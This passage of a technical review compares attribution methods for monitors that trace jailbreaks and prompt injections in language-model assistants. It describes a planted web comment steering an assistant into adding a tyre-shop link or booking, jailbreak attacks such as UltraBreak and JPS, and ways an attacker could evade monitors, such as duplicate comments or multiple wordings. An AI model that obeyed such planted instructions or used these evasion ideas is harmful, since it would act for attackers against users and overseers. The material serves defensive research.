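The code in Hugging Face's *mPLUG-Owl3-1B-241014 / modeling_hyper_qwen2.py* also sets a constant of one millionth, which keeps the denominator from reaching zero. With all weights equal to 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13). The second vector is twice as long as the first, but the model would make the same prediction from either.

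Zhang and colleagues describe $h_1$ only as the vector at the last hidden layer, so it is unclear whether they measure its length before or after this step. The two lengths are quite different attribution targets.

If $h_1$ is taken before normalisation, the model discards its length. An image token then gets a high score for stretching the vector, even though stretching doesn't affect the prediction. Normalisation also contradicts B7. Suppose the later tokens do depend on $h_1$, through the normalised vector that the model uses. Any function $f$ of that vector satisfies $f(c h_1) = f(h_1)$ for every positive $c$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ gives $h_1^{T} \nabla f = 0$, so the gradient is perpendicular to $h_1$, but B7 requires it to be parallel.

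Normalisation removes nearly all information about scale. If all the weights were 1, the vector's length would always be $\sqrt{d}$ and every score would be zero. With learned weights, the length depends on the vector's direction and is greater when more of the vector lies in the entries with large weights. With weights of 1 and 2, for example, (3, 4) has a length of 2.42 after normalisation and (4, 3) has a length of 2.04. This length does affect the prediction, through the model's confidence.

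### Results for aligned attacks

An attribution target can work in practice even if the theorem used to justify it doesn't hold. Zhang and colleagues compared the norm with the first token's logit on Qwen2-VL, masking the top 5% of image tokens in each case. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Attack | First-token logit | Hidden-state norm |
|---|---|---|
| First token not aligned | 0.91% | 0.91% |
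| First token aligned | 30.91% | 24.55% |
| UltraBreak | 13.08% | 7.88% |
| JPS | 31.54% | 20.19% |

The first two rows come from a controlled comparison, in which the norm has only a small advantage. Alignment raised the success rate by 30 percentage points with the logit and about 24 with the norm, so changing the target removed only about a fifth of that increase. The difference may be due to chance. The paper's percentages in this series are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests 110 test attacks, of which 34 succeeded with the logit and 27 with the norm. If the samples were separate, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, roughly the size of the difference. A paired comparison on the same images could be more precise.

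UltraBreak and JPS, the two jailbreak methods that steer the opening words, provide stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested them on the full AdvBench collection of harmful requests, and the percentages are consistent with 520 cases. Assuming that total, the number of attacks that succeeded despite the defence fell from 68 to 41 for UltraBreak and from 164 to 105 for JPS. These drops are too large to put down to chance. Without any defence, UltraBreak succeeded 71.5% of the time and JPS 97.7%.

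The norm was the better target on both attacks, but it's less clear that alignment explains these two results. A jailbreak that turns a refusal into "Sure" changes the first token, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the first token stayed the same. JPS also puts part of its attack in the text, and masking the image can't remove that part.

The comparison leaves out the gradient of the attacker's whole reply, which the norm is meant to approximate. The attacker's reply is known in an experiment, unlike in deployment, so computing this gradient takes one more backward pass. A rank correlation between its scores and the norm's would test the theorem directly. Masking by the whole-reply gradient would also help explain the remaining failures. If it stopped nearly all of the aligned attacks, the norm would be a poor substitute. If about a quarter still succeeded, the cause would be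 masking only 5% of the image, or a limitation of gradients generally, and a better target wouldn't help much.

GTM seems to do little harm to a model's ordinary performance. Zhang and colleagues state in their summary for the machine-learning conference ICML that it preserved the model's usefulness, and they found virtually no loss of performance on MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about images. Some rival defences did much worse. DiffPure, which regenerates the picture with a diffusion model, garbled the text on a wine list so badly that the assistant added up the wrong prices, while the assistant with GTM got the total right. GTM's result is reassuring because it blanks part of every image, and the most influential tokens in a clean image might well be ones that the answer depends on.

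### The norm as confidence

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, give the norm a clearer meaning. They take the last hidden state after normalisation, $y$, from which the model computes its logits as $z = Wy$. Each row of the matrix $W$ belongs to one token in the vocabulary. To score an input token $x_t$, they choose a direction $v$ and measure how far a small change in the token can move $y$ along it:

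$$\text{score}_t = \|v^{T} J_t\|_2, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}.$$

One backward pass scores every input token. The direction determines the target, and Liu and colleagues propose three:

- *Semantic Scope* uses the row of $W$ for a chosen token, which makes the target that token's logit.
- *Temperature Scope* uses the direction of $y$ itself, which makes the target the length of $y$.
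- *Fisher Scope* uses the direction in which a small movement of $y$ changes the whole prediction most.

Temperature Scope is the same formula as GTM's score, provided that GTM takes $h_1$ after normalisation.

The name comes from the softmax temperature, the constant by which FJD, the jailbreak detector, divided the logits. If we write $y$ as its length $\beta$ times a vector of length 1, the logits are $\beta$ times a fixed set of numbers, so a longer vector acts like a lower temperature. In the three-token vocabulary, the logits were 3, 1 and 0, and the top token had a probability of 0.84. Doubling the length of $y$ gives logits of 6, 2 and 0 and raises that probability to 0.98. Halving it gives logits of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 and lowers the probability to 0.63. Changing the length changes how much probability the top token gets but keeps the tokens in the same order.

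Liu and colleagues make this precise with *entropy*, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, a standard measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If only $\beta$ changes,

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta V,$$

where $V$ is the variance of the logits at $\beta = 1$, weighted by the current probabilities. $V$ is positive unless all the logits are equal, so entropy always falls as the vector gets longer. The factor $-\beta V$ is the same for every input token, and ranking the tokens by their effect on the length therefore gives the same order as ranking them by this effect on entropy.

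The equivalence holds only if the length of $y$ changes and its direction doesn't. An input can also affect confidence by changing the direction of $y$. If this makes another token as likely as the top one, the model becomes less certain, but Temperature Scope does not detect the change if the length stays the same.

For some tasks, confidence is the natural thing to explain. Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.2 continue series of two-digit numbers. Its prediction is often a bell curve over neighbouring values. The curve's variance is inversely proportional to $\beta$, so Temperature Scope shows which earlier numbers made the forecast narrow. For a chaotic series, it gave high scores to stretches of the past that resembled the most recent one.

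### Attributing the whole prediction

Fisher Scope starts from a more general aim, which is to explain the full set of next-token probabilities instead of one token's score. The obvious measure of change is the KL divergence between the prediction before and after a small change $\delta$ to an input token. But its gradient is always zero at the original input, so an ordinary gradient attribution would give every token a score of zero. The divergence can't be negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the original input is its minimum, where the slope is flat. The algebra agrees:

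$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \delta} \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_i(\delta)}\bigg|_{\delta=0} = -\sum_i \frac{\partial p_i(\delta)}{\partial \delta}\bigg|_{\delta=0} = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their changes have to cancel.

The first sign of a change is in the second derivative. Moving one of two equal probabilities from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a divergence of about 0.0002, and moving it to 0.52 gives 0.0008, so twice the change has four times the effect. In general,

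$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{T} J_t^{T} F J_t\, \delta, \qquad F = W^{T}\big(\text{diag}(p) - p p^{T}\big) W.$$

$F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly the prediction responds when $y$ moves in each direction. Fisher Scope finds the direction with the strongest response, $u_1$, and uses it as $v$. Second derivatives normally take a lot of computation, but the formula gives $F$ directly from the probabilities, so one backward pass is enough. On Llama 3.2 1B, $u_1$ accounted for about 37% of the total response on average, but adding up to 255 more directions improved the attributions only slightly.

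A case with two tokens shows what Fisher Scope explains when the model is choosing between two ways to continue. If their rows in $W$ are $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the first has probability $p$, then

$$F = p(1-p)\,(w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^{T},$$

and $u_1$ points along $w_1 - w_2$. The score of each input token is then its effect on the gap between the two logits, divided by a constant. Fisher Scope drops the factor $p(1-p)$, so the scores don't shrink as the model becomes certain, which solves the saturation problem. On the puncture page, however, the gap at the first position is still the one between "The" and "This". The planted comment ranks last there, as it did with the log-odds.

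Applied at the position where the link begins, the same method would compare starting a link with ending the summary, and should rank the comment first. The position therefore matters more than the choice between logit, norm and Fisher direction. But a later position gives up the early warning that made the norm attractive, because the model has to write the summary first.

A monitor that removes whole passages can use KL divergence without any of this machinery, since removing a passage is a large change and the divergence isn't zero. HETA, the method that follows attention routes inside the network, already includes such a term for a single target token. A monitor could also compute the divergence at every position of a finished reply and add up the results. Take the link's first token again, with its probability of 0.9 with the comment and 0.001 without it. Treating everything else as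 one alternative, the divergence at that position is

$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.001} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.999} \approx 5.9 \text{ nats},$$

while at "The" it would be close to zero.

By the chain rule for KL divergence, this sum and the sequence target are equal when averaged over the replies the model might write. For a single reply, the sum has the advantage that no term is negative, so credit a passage earns at one token can't be cancelled at another, as happened to Palm Coast with golf and hiking. Dilution remains a problem. The monitor also needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which a commercial service is unlikely to provide.

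### Tests on single words

Liu and colleagues compared the three scopes with a deletion test on six open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In one task, LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. In the other, IWSLT2017, the model predicts the last word of an English translation from German. For each of 1,000 passages per task, the researchers replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of the input tokens with zeros and measured how far the correct word's log-probability fell. The table shows the average fall for four of the twelve model-task combinations, and a larger fall is better. The earlier methods were Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input.

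| Model and task | Random | Better earlier method | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | 0.26 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, translation | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The best scope beat the best earlier method by a statistically significant margin in 10 of the 12 combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients won the other, on Gemma 3 4B. Picking the best scope each time favors the new methods, but only slightly, since Fisher Scope alone had the better average in 11 combinations and Temperature Scope in 9. Most of the margins are small compared with every method's lead over random deletion.

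Still, it is surprising that Fisher and Temperature Scope usually found the tokens that the correct word depended on better than methods aimed at that word, since neither uses information about which word is correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that affect the whole prediction are also the ones that its likely words depend on most.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation. The methods aimed at the correct word all explained its logit, while the test measured its log-probability. Nguyen found that these two scores can rank inputs quite differently. Fisher Scope, like the log-probability, ignores inputs that raise every logit equally, because $F$ subtracts the average. A gradient of the correct word's log-probability would have been a fairer comparison, and it takes no more computation.

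The results also depended on how tokens were deleted. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with a padding token instead of zeros, Temperature Scope went from losing on Gemma 3 4B to winning by 0.48 to 0.42. All of these tests concern one word of ordinary text. A target that works well for finding the tokens that matter to the next word may still be no use for finding those that matter to a word forty positions later.

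### Confidence and intent

Even when a confidence target is faithful, a monitor needs to know what the model is becoming confident about. A tyre pressure from the article and a web address from the planted comment can both score highly, and the monitor can't tell evidence from an instruction by the scores. Sudden jumps in the token-level scores have the same problem.

Temperature Scope and GTM both use the length of the gradient, so a passage that lowers the model's confidence can score as highly as one that raises it. Keeping the sign of the effect wouldn't reliably identify attacks, because they can raise or lower confidence, as they did in the tests of FJD.

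A confidence target can therefore help choose which passages to examine, as long as something else judges what they contain. *AgentWatcher* divides the work this way, passing influential text to a second model with written rules.

Another option is to pick a direction with a known meaning. *Dynamic Token Reweighting* (Jiang, 2026) describes a defence for vision-language models built on a *refusal direction*, which is the difference between the model's average last-token activations on 32 harmful prompts and on 32 harmless ones. For each new input, the defence uses this direction to adjust the weight of the image tokens in four optimisation steps. Liu and colleagues' method accepts any direction, so a monitor could also use this one as $v$ to find which parts of the input moved the model towards or away from refusing. That is much closer to intent than the norm is, at least for jailbreaks.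 It wouldn't help with the tyre shop, because recommending a shop is harmless and wouldn't normally trigger a refusal. A monitor for injections would need a direction learned from cases where the model followed planted instructions and cases where it ignored them.

Internal states contain usable information about attacks. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, 2025) detects jailbreaks of vision-language models from their activations, without fine-tuning, and outperformed earlier detectors. But the last layer may not be the best place to look. *SafePTR* (2025) measured how removing harmful input at different layers affected attack success, and found that only a few early-to-middle layers were especially vulnerable. Later tokens can also attend to the states in those layers, which they can't do with $h_1$.

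### Attribution graphs of jailbreaks

Some researchers trace the computation inside the network instead of reducing it to one number. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compares how Llama-2-7B-Chat processed 30 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a harmless prompt, such as a question about cooking techniques, and an attack, such as one that moves from cooking to chemistry to explosives.

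Wagle and colleagues first trained *transcoders*, small networks that re-express a layer's output as a few active features out of 4,096. In the resulting graph, the nodes are features and the edges show how strongly one feature drives another, whereas CAGE's graph connects tokens. The researchers then took the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph and measured how much the paths' weights changed under the attack, which they call path rerouting.

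Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting correlated with success at 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72, $p = 0.010$). Three other measures, including the number of features the attack suppressed, showed no significant correlation. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route around the model's safety features instead of switching them off. This hypothesis is interesting, but it is based on only four successes, and correcting for the four measures tested would raise the $p$-value to about 0.04.

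Attempts to confirm it by intervention failed. For each of the four successful attacks, Wagle and colleagues switched off the three features that the attack had activated most, but the model never returned to refusing. Yet they write in the abstract that targeted interventions improved robustness. The attacks might work through many features at once, as the researchers suggest, or the graphs might have identified the wrong features. The graphs also cover only the early layers.

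In one of the successful attacks, the model's answer to the explosives question began "As a responsible and ethical AI language" and then moved on to technical content. A monitor that explained only the first few tokens would have explained what looked like the start of a refusal.

Wagle and colleagues also ran their method on 500 further pairs of harmless prompts and attacks with unrelated subjects, such as Mongolian throat singing and counterfeit currency. Path rerouting was zero for all 500, including the 42 successful attacks, because the two graphs in each pair had no paths in common. The method therefore needs a harmless prompt that closely resembles the attack. For the puncture page, a monitor could make one by deleting a passage and running the assistant again, but leave-one-out tests the same deletion with far less computation and shows directly whether the link becomes less likely.

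## The case for contrasting two possible outputs

Someone investigating the puncture summary wants to know why the assistant added a link to the tyre shop instead of ending the summary. The user's request and the article both helped produce the link, but they would have helped produce an ordinary ending too. A contrastive target removes these shared influences by subtracting the score of an alternative output, the foil, from the score of the output the model chose.

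Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this idea to language models. If the model chose token $c$ and the foil is $f$, the gradient for the embedding $x_i$ of an input token is

$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i}\,(S_c - S_f).$$

The score is either the length of $g_i$ or its product with the embedding. The product can be positive or negative, so it separates inputs that favoured the chosen token from inputs that favoured the foil. A third version removes an input token and measures how much the gap changes.

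In one example, GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution gives most of the credit to "from", which explains little more than why the next word ends in "-ing". If the attribution instead explains why GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying", the credit goes to "dog". If the alternative is "walking", the credit goes to "stop", presumably because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

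The subtraction also settles the choice between logits and log-probabilities, which ranked inputs so differently in Nguyen's experiment. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so

$$\log P_c - \log P_f = S_c - S_f.$$

With a difference of logits, an input that raises every logit equally scores zero, and the scores don't shrink as the model becomes certain. A difference of probabilities lacks these advantages. Inseq's *Step Functions* documentation lists both as ready-made targets, but they can behave quite differently. If the link has a probability of 0.9 and the foil 0.001, subtracting the foil's probability gives a result close to an ordinary attribution for the link.

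### Tests on grammar and on people

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". In each pair, a grammatical rule identifies the earlier word that settles the choice, here "Katherine". They ranked the words by score and averaged 1 divided by that word's rank, so the result is 1 if the word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2.

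| Grammatical choice | Method | Random | Ordinary | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun | Gradient length | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Gender of a pronoun | Removal | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Verb after a distracting noun | Gradient × input | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Noun after "this" or "these" | Gradient × input | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Noun after "this" or "these" | Removal | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

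The contrast helped in most of the tests but made results worse in the last two rows, where the deciding word comes immediately before the noun. Ordinary attributions tend to favour the preceding word anyway, so they may have picked the right word only because of its position. For most methods, the advantage of the contrast grew with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one. That is encouraging for monitoring, since a planted comment may be thousands of tokens from the link, but the average distances in BLiMP were all under four tokens.

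Checking an attribution against a grammatical rule tests its plausibility more than its faithfulness, because the model may have used a different clue. In "Many people have", for example, either "many" or "people" is enough to choose the right verb.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Switching from non-contrastive to contrastive explanations raised their accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% with gradient × input, and from 63.1% to 64.6% with removal. These gains of about 1.5 percentage points are small, and choosing between two words suits contrastive explanations particularly well.

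### Later versions

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, replaced the gradient with a decomposition called ALTI-Logit. A token's logit is the sum of what each layer adds to it. ALTI-Logit divides each attention layer's contribution among the positions that the layer read from, and then traces those positions back to the input tokens that had been mixed into them. If two positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and a word supplied half of the first and a quarter of the second, the word's score is 5 + 1 = 6. For a contrast, the method subtracts the word's score for the foil:

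$$\Delta_{(c-f)\leftarrow s} = \Delta_{c\leftarrow s} - \Delta_{f\leftarrow s}.$$

Ferrando and colleagues used the same measure as Yin and Neubig, but dropped two sets of sentences because of the problem with "many". On GPT-2 XL, ALTI-Logit did best where the subject was far from its verb. At an average distance of 16 tokens, it scored 0.63, against 0.49 for the length of the contrastive gradient and 0.41 for removal. It did worse than the gradient on some other tests. It also leaves part of the logit unexplained, because it doesn't divide the feed-forward layers' contributions among the input tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adapts ALTI-Logit to the Llama family.

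Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried contrastive attribution on real mistakes by Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They collected failures in instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and located the first token where each reply went wrong. In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". With "and" as the foil, the attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma in this model, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

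Tan and colleagues also tested faithfulness on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, which divides the logit gap among the inputs of each layer in turn, and 3.7 with a plain gradient. Both numbers are small, given that inputs in the agent tasks averaged about 12,000 tokens. But they didn't compare these results with masking random tokens, and none of the failures was an attack.

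### Where aligned replies diverge

Suppose a monitor has the assistant's actual summary of the puncture page and a reference summary without the link. Both start with "The", so the chosen token and the foil are the same at that position, and the target is $S_{\text{The}} - S_{\text{The}} = 0$. The target stays at zero however the input changes, so every attribution method gives every part of the page a score of exactly zero. This is the right result because the summaries don't yet differ. A first-token target would still rank the parts of the page, but that ranking would have nothing to do with the link.

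The contrast becomes informative at the first position where the replies differ, which is where the actual reply continues with the link and the reference reply ends. The table gives illustrative effects on the two logits.

| Part of the input | Link | Ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 9.0 | 10.5 | −1.5 |
| Article | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Planted comment | 8.4 | −0.8 | 9.2 |

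When the target is the link's logit, the user's request ranks first because it raises the logit of anything that might come at the end of a summary. Contrasting the link with stopping puts the comment far ahead and gives the request a negative score, which correctly shows that the request favoured stopping.

The same cancellation works for whole replies. Write $y$ for the actual reply, $r$ for the reference and $d$ for the position of the first difference. Every token before $d$ has the same probability in both replies, so

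$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x) = \log p(y_{\ge d} \mid x, y_{<d}) - \log p(r_{\ge d} \mid x, y_{<d}).$$

Contrasting two outputs removes much of the dilution that affects the sequence target. In the earlier example, the user's request outranked the injected text only because of its effect on the 34 ordinary tokens. If the planted tokens come last and the reference consists of those same 34 tokens, that effect cancels out.

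The procedure for a monitor is then:

1. Save the assistant's reply and obtain a reference reply.
2. Compare them token by token and find the first difference.
3. Give the model the original input and the shared prefix, and compute the difference between the logits of the two next tokens.
4. Attribute that difference to the parts of the input, with the prefix held fixed.

Sarti and colleagues' paper on Inseq gives a real example of aligning two outputs. A model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with "leraar", a male teacher, and they compared this with a version using the gender-neutral "leerkracht". Both translations start with "De", where every difference in attribution is 0.00. At the noun, the probabilities differ by 0.23. The next word, "verliest", is the same in both translations, but its probabilities differ by 0.13 because it follows different nouns.

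After the point where the two replies first differ, a comparison mixes the effect of the input with the effect of the earlier words in each reply. The Inseq software can make this worse. It matches the replies position by position unless the user supplies an alignment, so one extra word in the reference reply would pair every later token with the wrong one.

Stopping at the first difference isn't safe either. An attacker could add a harmless instruction to start the output with "Summary:", which would move the first difference to the first word. The monitor would correctly trace that word to the comment, but might classify it as harmless formatting and stop before reaching the link.

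### Finding the affected tokens first

Two replies can also differ for trivial reasons. Most assistants sample tokens partly at random, and even a model that always picks the most probable token may switch from "The" to "This" after a minor change to the page. A better approach is to keep the actual reply, find the tokens that depend on the suspect material, and make a foil for each.

*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two possible outputs using a method called PECoRe. The method first re-scores the model's output without the context, in this case the preceding sentences of a document, and marks the tokens whose predictions change most as *context-sensitive*. For each marked token, it keeps everything the model had written before it and finds the token the model would have written next without the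 context. This token is the foil, and PECoRe attributes the contrast between the marked token and the foil to the words of the context.

The contrast depends heavily on whether the two outputs share a prefix. In one example, a model translating into French writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" with the context and "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" without it. These sentences differ from the first word. But if the model has to begin with "Sont-" and doesn't have the context, it continues with "ils". The contrast is then between "elles" and "ils", the feminine and masculine forms of "they".

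Starting with the affected tokens also avoids explaining words that don't depend on the context. On one set of dialogue translations, the larger of two OpusMT models translated an ambiguous pronoun correctly 83% of the time, but it needed the context in only 58% of cases. In the rest, a default such as the masculine form was correct. These cases resemble the aligned "The" on the puncture page.

Sarti and colleagues compared several ways of finding context-sensitive tokens on 650 human-annotated translations. Measuring the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the context worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities of the chosen word. Measuring the share of gradient attribution that fell on the context worked poorly. A monitor that simply adds up the attribution on untrusted text may therefore be bad at identifying which parts of a reply depend on that text.

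PECoRe can also find influences that nobody thought to look for, which a monitor needs to do. In one sports report, a model translated the rugby score "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe traced this to the time "10:00" in the previous sentence. However, the tests used small translation models and measured agreement with human annotations, so they are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

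PECoRe takes little computation. A single re-scoring pass without the context gives the model's predictions at every position, which are enough to find the affected tokens and choose a foil for each. The attribution then takes at least one more pass.

The harder problem is deciding what to remove. In translation, the context is separate from the sentence to translate, but on the puncture page, the untrusted material includes the article itself. Removing the whole page would make "inner tube" as unlikely as the link, and almost every content word would look context-sensitive. The monitor therefore has to remove one passage at a time, which takes 40 passes for a page of 40 sentences. This is in effect leave-one-out, which already shows which passage the link depends on. The contrast adds a check that the passage made the link more likely relative to an ordinary ending, rather than just making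 both more likely.

### Choosing the foil

A contrast cancels every influence that the two outputs share, including any from the attacker. If the planted comment raises the likelihood of the foil as much as that of the chosen token, the comment scores zero. The choice of foil therefore affects security as well as clarity.

Using the *second most likely token* as the contrast requires no extra computation, because the model has already scored it. But that token may begin another version of the same attack. Suppose the assistant begins its advertisement with "Visit" and the second most likely token is "Try". If the comment adds 6 to both logits, the difference between them stays the same, so the comment's effect cancels out of the attribution. An attacker who knows the rule could make this more likely by planting several wordings of the same recommendation.

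A *fixed refusal* such as "I cannot" needs no reference run, and an attacker can't change its text. It suits jailbreaks, where the model should have refused. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces refusal to a single output token and tests this simplification by comparing replies to harmful prompts with replies to successful jailbroken versions of them. The first word was the same in 10.0% of 1,018 cases for a Llama model and 5.5% of 1,504 cases for Gemma-2. But these cases were concentrated in a few jailbreak methods, where they were very common, and an attacker can choose one of those methods. Comparing the replies at their first difference, such as "cannot" and "can" after "I", solves the problem. A refusal is the wrong foil for the puncture page because it would show why the assistant agreed to summarise the article.

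The *reply without the untrusted material* is the most natural foil for a prompt injection. It requires the monitor to generate a second full reply, or to run one re-scoring pass if it uses PECoRe's method. If removing all the untrusted material would make the task impossible, the monitor can instead remove one passage at a time, repeating this step for each passage.

This foil fails if the attacker can influence the reference reply. If the page contains two copies of the comment and the monitor removes only one, the reference may end with the same link. The replies then don't differ, so the contrast is zero everywhere and the attack looks like normal behaviour. The same could happen if the assistant had saved the instruction in its memory or found it again on another page while writing the reference. Random removal, as in ContextCite, helps when both copies are on the page.

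Checking foils carefully reduces these risks, but it leaves many cases without a usable foil. Tan and colleagues looked for the highest-ranked alternative token that put the reply back on a correct path. They searched the model's ten most likely tokens, then those of a larger model, and then chose a token by hand. They found usable pairs for 17% of the agent failures and 41% of the mathematics failures. Across the four benchmarks, they excluded 37% to 68% of failures because no foil met this requirement. A monitor should find a usable foil more often, because its reference reply only has to be free of the attack, not perfect.

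The exact choice among reasonable foils may matter less. When Tan and colleagues tried three other foils in each of 12 cases, on average 7.5 of the 10 input tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same, though 12 cases is a small sample. A new foil changed the explanation completely in the "barking" example, but "crying" and "walking" differ from "barking" in different ways, whereas Tan and colleagues' foils were all plausible alternatives to the same mistake.

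### Using many clean replies

An obvious objection is that a summary has no single correct ending. The assistant could have stopped, added a safety tip or mentioned a video in the article, and a monitor that picks one of these has no good reason to prefer it. The way to deal with this is to contrast the link with everything that the model might have written on a clean input. Let $q_k$ be the probability of token $k$ after the shared prefix when the suspect passage is missing. The target becomes

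$$S_c - \sum_k q_k S_k.$$

Yin and Neubig didn't test this extension of their formula. If $q$ puts all its probability on one token, the result is the ordinary contrast. If $q$ is instead the model's own prediction on the attacked page, held constant, the gradient equals the gradient of the log-probability.

That comparison shows why a clean distribution is useful. Suppose the link has a probability of 0.9 and the ending 0.09 on the attacked page, and that without the comment the figures are 0.001 and 0.95. The comment changes the two logits as in the table above and no others. A log-probability gradient subtracts an average in which the link itself has most of the weight, so the comment's score is only about 0.9. With the clean distribution, the score is 9.2. The comment ranks first either way, but the larger score is much easier to tell from noise.

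The KL divergence between the predictions with and without the context also uses the whole distribution. PECoRe can use it to find the affected tokens and as the target of the attribution. Its gradient doesn't vanish here, because the two predictions already differ. Sarti and colleagues found that KL divergence and the simple difference in probabilities were the most robust targets they tried, although the results varied a lot between examples.

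Both targets need the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. If a service returns only text but lets the monitor fix the start of a reply, the monitor can instead sample several clean continuations from the shared prefix. If 20 continuations contain no link, the monitor can be 95% confident that the link's probability on a clean input is below about 14%. That bound is low enough to make a link suspicious, but 20 samples are far too few to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 5%. Sampling also has the same weakness as using a single reference. If a second copy of the comment remains on the page, the link will appear in the supposedly clean continuations, and the more often it appears, the smaller the contrast.

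## The case for the action the model is about to take

A contrastive target needs a good foil, and many cases don't have one. If the assistant can send emails, make bookings or move money, a monitor can instead explain the *tool call* that takes the action and ignore the prose around it. The most serious harm usually happens when one of these calls runs. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes tool calls rather than free text for this reason.

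Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the puncture page and email the article's title to a friend, Priya. The comment at the foot of the page is now an instruction to any AI reading it to book a service at the tyre shop, and the assistant proposes a booking. The tool call for the booking is about 20 tokens long and includes the tool's name, the shop and a date. The software that runs the tools has to parse the call anyway, so the monitor can locate exactly where the target begins and ends. The monitor can also hold back the booking for a few seconds without delaying the summary.

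The attribution has to explain the whole tool call, not just its first token, because a payment to a thief starts with the same tool name as a payment to a friend.

### Weighing the user's request against the page

*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that the user's request should be the main reason for any consequential action. When an injection succeeds, some external text becomes the main reason instead. CausalArmor checks for this whenever the agent proposes a *privileged* action, such as writing a file or sending a message, but not when it proposes a search or a read.

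The measure is leave-one-out. For a proposed action $Y$ in context $C$, the influence of a part $X$ is

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X), \qquad \bar{\Delta}_X = \frac{\Delta_X(Y)}{|Y|},$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in the action. $X$ is either the user's request $U$ or an untrusted span $S$, which in CausalArmor is the entire result of one earlier tool call. The system flags every span for which

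$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau.$$

At the default margin of $\tau = 0$, the method flags a span only if the span had more influence than the user's request. With a larger margin, it flags more spans.

The table gives illustrative log-probabilities for two 20-token calls, one that emails Priya and one that books the service. The assistant has also read the user's calendar.

| Part removed | Email to Priya | Booking at the shop |
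|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | −4 |
| User's request | −33 | −6 |
| Puncture page | −13 | −40 |
| Calendar | −4 | −5 |

For the email, the influences per token are 1.5 for the request, 0.5 for the page and 0.05 for the calendar. For the booking, they are 0.1, 1.8 and 0.05. A margin of zero flags the page for the booking and nothing for the email. A margin of 1.2 also flags the page for the email, because 0.5 is more than 1.5 − 1.2.

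Dividing by length doesn't change the ranking, so it makes no difference when the margin is zero. With other margins it can cause problems, because Kim and colleagues count any reasoning the model writes along with the call as part of $Y$. If the email came after 180 tokens of reasoning that depended on none of the three parts, the influences would fall to 0.15, 0.05 and 0.005, and a margin of 1.2 would flag everything.

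Like other monitors without access to the agent's probabilities, CausalArmor uses a smaller open model as a stand-in. The stand-in, Gemma 3 12B, processes the full context and all the altered versions in one batch. This seems to work if the stand-in is large enough. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, stand-ins of more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those of more than 12 billion caught nearly all.

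A flag triggers a rewrite rather than blocking the action. Another model removes any instructions from the flagged span, and the agent then chooses again. Because the span is a whole tool result, the attribution identifies only the page, and the rewriting model has to find the comment within it.

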